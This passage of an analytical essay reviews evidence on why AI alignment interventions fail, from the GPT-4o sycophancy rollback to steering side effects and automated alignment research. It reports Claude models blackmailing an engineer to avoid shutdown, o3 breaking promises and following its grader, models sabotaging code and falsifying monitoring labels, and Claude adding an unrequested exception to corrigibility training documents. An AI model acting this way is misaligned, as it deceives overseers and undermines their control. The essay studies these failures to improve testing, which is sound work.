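| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer until the weight on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data passes one third, and then it favours flattery. Two changes that each raised the weight by 20 percentage points would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would push the weight past one third. OpenAI tests many changes separately before combining them, and it says that each had looked beneficial individually. It offered this explanation as an early assessment, without results from removing the changes one at a time, so the cause is plausible but not established.

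The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, so this one relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had just rewarded. It could therefore hardly show that approval had become a poor guide.

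Later research supports this explanation of why the live test failed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, people preferred the sycophantic models even when those models gave bad advice, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The advice also made people less likely to apologize and more convinced that they were right. If a company chooses between two models by asking users which they prefer, it may pick the more harmful one.

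Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each model before launch, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and decided to launch.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

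OpenAI had wanted a default personality that felt "more intuitive and effective", and its published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. By that standard the update had a reverse effect. If the target was instead users' approval, the update seems to have succeeded, with flattery as a side effect. Like Facebook in its 2018 ranking change, OpenAI rewarded a reaction it could count instead of the quality it wanted. OpenAI could undo its mistake more easily, because restoring the old model also restored its behaviour, whereas publishers who have adapted to a ranking system may not change back.

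### Warmer answers, more errors

A change of style alone can make a model less accurate, without any reward from users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

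| Questions | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four, adjusted for differences between models and tasks | 7.4 |
| All four, when the user also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All four, when the user also states a false belief | 11 |

These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points, which is above every average for plain questions.

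Ibrahim and colleagues interpret the 11-point increase as greater sycophancy. But the warm models made 7.4 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so only about 3.6 points of the increase depend on the user stating a false one. The experiment is stronger evidence that warmth training made models less accurate than that it made them more sycophantic.

The researchers also checked whether any retraining would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The warm models gave shorter answers than the originals, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length.

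GPT-4o's rewriting could have introduced errors that the models then learned. The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the original answers, but if 5% of all rewrites had distorted the content, a sample that size would have missed them about 8% of the time. Faulty rewrites cannot be the whole explanation, however, because errors also tended to rise when the researchers simply instructed three of the original models to be warm. That rise was smaller and did not occur on every task.

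A developer could easily have missed this side effect, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model trained on human writing may learn the two together. They acknowledge that commercial developers use more sophisticated training, which might prevent the problem.

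### Safety training that stopped at chat

Anthropic's safety training for its Claude models worked in the setting it covered but did too little when the models acted as agents, using tools such as email to pursue a goal with little supervision. In one fictional test scenario, an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut the model down, and the model can use the affair to blackmail him into stopping. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him.

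*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. Anthropic reported the same pattern in a November 2025 study, in which ordinary safety training improved models' behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks.

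For agents, this was close to a null result caused by too small a dose, because the training hardly covered the situations in which the model failed. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to the same conversations, the model improved faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were useless for the user's request. They call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in their introduction, but describe a small, significant improvement in their detailed results.

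### Training on the test and training on reasons

Anthropic's first remedy was to train the model on situations like those in the tests. The researchers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of the AI declining to act unethically. The last column of the table shows how often the model misbehaved, on average, across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word.

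| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios appeared to solve the problem on these tests, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covers a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in that audit, although in its training data the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

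Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on the test is therefore worse than ineffective, because the test can no longer be used to detect wider problems.

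Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, but one of their own checks complicates this. The last step in producing the advice was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The advice format therefore achieved very little by itself, and most of the benefit came from something in the rewritten answers, perhaps better reasoning or just higher quality.

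In one set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas the friendlier feelings between parties in survey experiments mostly faded within a week. But that later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test than training that rewards only completing tasks.

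The successes come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. The researchers had searched for striking failures, so the cases show that such behaviour still occurs but not how often.

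In another success, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced each of ten well-defined failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, software called a grader scores the model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader seems to reward. These look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

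Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, proceeded in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader rewards completing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second set of documents swapped the two preferences.
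2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

In the main task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds it can finish the job only by using that tool. The researchers tested early and late versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

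| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what the documents said the grader rewarded. When they said it rewarded honesty, the late version was the more honest of the two, with 9% broken promises compared with 24% for the early version. A test that made it obvious that honesty would earn a high score could therefore have shown improvement during training while the model was becoming less trustworthy in other conditions.

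The gap also widened on a second honesty task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators. The researchers had earlier used the method on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader more on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others. There was little change when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

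To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that another organization had deliberately trained to cheat. In one of these models, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in its ordinary version. In a second, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, includes an example that needed no artificial documents. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how common such answers are.

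This run trained o3 to be more capable and included no safety training, so the results describe a side effect of ordinary training rather than a failed attempt at alignment, and they do not establish how the released o3 behaves. The results matter for alignment because safety training often uses graders too. Højmark and colleagues argue that penalizing bad behaviour might only teach a model what graders check. That could explain why Anthropic's test-like scenarios improved results on the test but not on the audit, though Kutasov and colleagues did not measure whether their models became more sensitive to graders.

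### Steering a model from the inside

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to them:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Researchers typically find the direction for a trait, such as conciseness, by comparing the model's average activations on prompts that bring out the trait with those on prompts that suppress it.

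In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured what else changes when steering targets one behaviour. They tried to steer three open models on each of 67 behaviours, from giving concise answers to refusing harmful requests. Another AI model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 in two of the models and 47 in the third.

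Each successful intervention also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, depending on the model. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the scale, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. The researchers corrected for the thousands of comparisons, so chance can explain only a small share of the side effects. The scoring is a bigger concern because, although a second AI model largely agreed with the first, human raters reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of the 15 behaviours the researchers highlighted.

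The side effects of steering aren't always symmetrical. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. A developer therefore can't predict a side effect from the similarity of two steering directions alone. Ong and colleagues built a method that forecasts side effects using only the unsteered model. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

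In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two small models to find out whether steering is worth these side effects. They measured how strongly each method brought a chosen concept into the answers and how much it damaged fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. Stronger interventions generally had larger side effects. Any form of activation steering that had a stronger effect than a well-written instruction in the prompt also did more damage.

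Steering can still be useful when an instruction is too weak, because a developer can keep increasing the strength. A stronger intervention might also help when a change to a news feed is too weak, but with steering it has a clear downside. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to other languages, the intended effect often persisted while the side effects got worse. They drew their 500 concepts from a general list, so these results concern steering in general, not specifically its use to make models safer.

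### Null results, reverse effects and side effects

| Intervention | Where the evidence comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback signal in GPT-4o | Deployment | Side effect, or a reverse effect if the goal was better answers |
| Training for warmth | Laboratory | Side effect: more factual errors |
| Safety training based on chat | Laboratory tests of released models | Worked in chat, close to a null result for agents |
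| Training on test-like scenarios | Laboratory, partly with released models | Success on the test, null result in a wider audit |
| Training on advice, principles and stories | Laboratory, and Anthropic has used the methods in released models | Success on the test, and advice also did best in the audit |
| Training o3 for capability | Laboratory tests of unreleased versions | Side effect: behaviour depends more on the grader |
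| Activation steering | Laboratory | Mostly successful on the target, with many side effects |

Side effects are the most common failure in this group, and only the GPT-4o update can count as a reverse effect. One likely reason is that developers can test a model on its target thousands of times before release and discard any version that moves the wrong way. Ong and colleagues similarly excluded every behaviour that steering pushed significantly in the wrong direction, so their side-effect counts include no reversals of the target itself. Developers cannot screen for outcomes that nobody measures, which is how sycophancy reached ChatGPT's users.

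The table can't show how often alignment interventions fail. OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o because the update went wrong, and Kutasov and colleagues wrote mainly about methods that worked. Only the steering experiment started from a fixed list of behaviours and reported how many the researchers could change. Its success rate of 70–78% applies only to small models and one technique.

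## What can be learned about an alignment intervention before it is deployed?

A developer can learn a lot about how a change affects a model by running the changed and unchanged versions on the same tasks as often as it likes, but much less about what will happen once millions of people use the changed model. The experiments on feeds and nudges are most instructive about the effects of widespread use.

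### How alike are people and models as test subjects?

Alignment interventions have gone wrong in ways familiar from social media, including a badly chosen proxy (GPT-4o), a side effect (warmth training) and too small a dose (chat-based safety training). Users may also adapt, as publishers did to Facebook's ranking, by coming to rely on a model's advice or learning to get around its safeguards.

Most safety tests leave users out. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should measure how much more harm a person can do with a model than with conventional tools. This requires an experiment on people, with the usual drawbacks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and documented many shortcomings. They recommend identifying what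 a benchmark cannot measure as well as what it can.

Models are far easier to study in other respects. Nobody in the X experiment could use both feeds for the same seven weeks, so the researchers needed random assignment and thousands of people. A developer can copy a model, change one copy and give both the same tasks. Neither copy drops out, and the treatment of one can't affect the other's answers. If a change lowered a model's rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, a developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 480 runs of each version.

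The runs are also cheap. Allcott and colleagues promised participants about $2 million in their deactivation experiment, judging by the sums they offered. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents did 800 hours of research on one problem for about $18,000, including the cost of training models.

Thousands of test runs can still miss a rare failure. If a model fails none of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 3,000 runs without a failure, that upper limit is about one in 1,000. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had held one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have meant 500,000 failures a week. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may not hold if models recognise some tests and behave differently in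 them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Judging a proposal on paper

Before researchers can test an intervention, they have to decide which one is worth building. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton examined whether language models could help with that choice. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

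Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models the paper reports, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so if all 19 models had been guessing, the best could easily have scored near 60%. Fable 5 does show some sign of real skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. None of the other models scored clearly above chance.

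Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The human experts were not very reliable either. Before discussion, they agreed on 53% of pairs, barely above chance. Agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues discarded every pair without a wide and confident preference. In 23% of cases, people disagreed because they expected different outcomes, such as how well a technique would generalize, which a good forecast would have to get right. A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the raters had only about ten minutes per proposal. The published schedule, which gives 150 minutes for each batch of 15, supports this.

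The larger problem is that the labels record which projects researchers liked rather than which ones worked. A model could match every label and still choose the wrong intervention, as the judges did with the gym programmes.

### Trying 150 methods instead of predicting one

When an intervention can be tested quickly, there is less need to predict its effects. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents reduced ten failures in small open models. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For nine of the ten failures, they tested more than 150 methods. The best closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) of the gap between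 the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours designing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea improved every benchmark without damaging the model's general abilities.

The comparison between agents and people is better evidence for the value of feedback than for the agents' judgement. The people had one attempt and saw no results, while the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of trial and error to overtake them. The agents' score is also the highest of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the chance error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge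 both problems and don't treat the comparison as direct. In Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. These figures appear to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea, which favours the agents further.

The methods generalized well. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each of the ten failures from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on every hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost all of the failures in conversations with an automated auditor. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalize.

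All of this requires a failure that somebody can already measure. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as one of the main obstacles to their approach. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated alignment projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact. It reports that scores often failed to reflect the intent of the task, and that people who read the agents' long logs often misunderstood what had happened.

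### Predicting which traits training will spread

A theory of training could help developers predict failures that have no benchmark yet. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more common, along with any habits those answers share. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers want to replace the verbal arguments that dominate this question with testable quantities, and have checked the framework on real training runs.

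A much simpler model than theirs conveys the idea. Suppose that after each round of training

new share of answers with a trait = old share × (average reward with the trait ÷ average reward of all answers)

If 10% of a model's answers show a trait and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest earn 0.5, the overall average is 0.53 and the trait's share rises to 15% after one round and about 54% after five. A trait that starts at 1% reaches only about 10% after five rounds, so a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning strongly affects the result. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

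The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as figuring out what the grader rewards. Suppose a training run has room for 1,000 tasks. If they are all of one kind, a trick that suits that kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are split evenly among 50 kinds, each trick has only 20 chances, but looking for what the grader rewards still has 1,000. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. More varied training may be one reason that late versions of o3 followed their grader more closely, though comparing versions from one training run cannot establish this.

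The prediction is awkward for developers, because more varied training is also a natural remedy for good behaviour that doesn't generalize. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

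A method may also work on one model but not another. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved models on a broad range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with one open model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

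### What is a passed test worth?

Suppose a third of proposed changes help, a third do nothing and a third do harm, and that a test passes 90% of the helpful ones, 50% of the useless ones and 30% of the harmful ones. The share of passing changes that help is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 53%

and 18% of them do harm. If a developer released ten changes that had passed, the chance that at least one was harmful would be about 86%. The inputs are invented, but they show which features of a testing programme matter most.

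| Changes that remain | Help | Do nothing | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| After a second, equally good test that makes independent errors | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| After a second test with exactly the same blind spots | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| After one test, if only 10% of proposals help and the rest divide evenly | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Adding tests helps only if their errors differ. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could convince developers that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if no AI agent is sabotaging the work. If the same hard-to-detect error affects ten favourable studies, they may provide little more evidence than one.

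The last row of the table is a reason to track how often proposals succeed. Even with the same test, a developer whose ideas are mostly bad will release more harmful changes than helpful ones.

### Checking the dose and the side effects

The easiest precaution is to check that the intervention changes what it is supposed to change. A count would have shown in advance that a filter for untrustworthy sources would remove few posts from most Facebook feeds, and that tools rarely appeared in Claude 4's safety training.

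In an anecdote in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would train a model to accept correction, even in extreme cases. The model's consent to objectionable retraining stayed at zero however many documents it trained on. Claude had added an exception that Lundqvist never asked for, which allowed a model to decline a change it found abhorrent. The experiment was therefore a poor test of the idea, because the documents did not teach the model to accept correction in extreme cases.

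Reading a sample of the training data takes a few hours, but the reader can miss rare faults. If 1% of documents contained a fault, a reader would need to check about 300 random documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. A large intervention also doesn't guarantee an effect, as the experiment with like-minded sources on Facebook showed.

Measuring outcomes that a change was not meant to affect would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, and does catch the errors that warmth training causes. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. When Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap,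 close to the 72% that the released model closed.

Measuring more outcomes produces more false alarms, but a developer can repeat any worrying test on fresh questions, which is easier with models than with people. If it measures 50 independent outcomes and counts only harms that appear both times, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 72% to about 3%. A developer can still miss harms it didn't think to measure, and Chen and colleagues concede that their methods may have damaged abilities they didn't test.

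### Unlike cases and recorded forecasts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in familiar tests but not in very different ones, a weakness that an audit on situations unlike the training data would have exposed. Developers have published a fair amount about such audits. The revised system card for GPT-6 Astra states which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test based on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

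A good audit takes considerable resources to build and becomes less reliable as developers use it to make choices. If a developer picks the best of ten versions by audit score, the winner's score is partly luck, and the developer is now optimizing for the audit. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using the hidden benchmark to choose a method and saving the automated auditor for the final check. Even an audit that differs from the training may not resemble real use.

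Writing down forecasts before a test takes almost no effort. Each proposer could state the expected effect, the chance of harm and the result that would stop the launch. Such a record would have revealed the overconfidence of the people who predicted gym visits and nudge effects, and given OpenAI a rule for weighing its expert testers' unease about GPT-4o against favourable numbers. In Chen and colleagues' system, each agent had to describe its method and reasons in a short paper before training. Software then locked the text so that the agent could not invent a justification afterwards, but these papers contained no predicted results.

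The measures also need to be set in advance. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2%, and a few hours later as 2%. The figure for its predecessor fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, so the reported reduction from that model to Astra grew from 66% to 79%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. The correction may well have been right, but outsiders could have judged it more easily if OpenAI had published the method before the results.

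Forecasts don't prevent harm by themselves, and if harmful changes are rare, a team will need a long time to build a useful track record of predicting them.

### Slow releases and tests of removal

Some effects appear only after people have used a model for months. OpenAI's live test of GPT-4o relied on users' approval, and Facebook's 2018 ranking change left no comparison group. A developer can avoid both problems by releasing a change in stages, keeping a random group of users on the old version, and asking both groups about their decisions and relationships as well as their satisfaction.

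The groups could be small relative to the number of users. If 50,000 people in each group answered a survey, a simple comparison would give an interval of about ±0.012 SD around the estimate. That is precise enough to detect an effect as small as the 0.027 SD reduction in polarization from Stray and colleagues' rankers.

Developers release models in stages. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to start with "a limited set of organizations" and reach all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days are enough to notice a striking failure, but not to notice users growing dependent on a model's advice. Unless the developer selects the first users at random, they will also differ from later users in ways that make a comparison misleading. To keep a comparison group for months, the developer must run two versions, withhold a possible improvement from some people, and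 end the comparison if the old version turns out to be dangerous. People in the two groups also influence each other whenever they share a model's answers.

When several changes each look harmless but the combination does not, a developer can look for the cause by retraining the model with one change left out at a time. This would have helped OpenAI find out why GPT-4o became sycophantic. Testing ten changes this way takes ten extra training runs, and leaving out every pair would take another 45, which is practical for a small model but perhaps not for the largest. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they left out the rewriting step from their training on ethical advice. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their research system one at a time. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the share of the sycophancy gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but they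 ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance.

A developer can easily restore an old model, but its users may not return to their old habits, just as switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the effect of switching it on. For example, someone who has taken a flattering model's advice for six months may have stopped asking friends. A developer could test for such lasting effects by returning a random half of a new model's users to the old version and comparing them several weeks later with people who had used the old version throughout.
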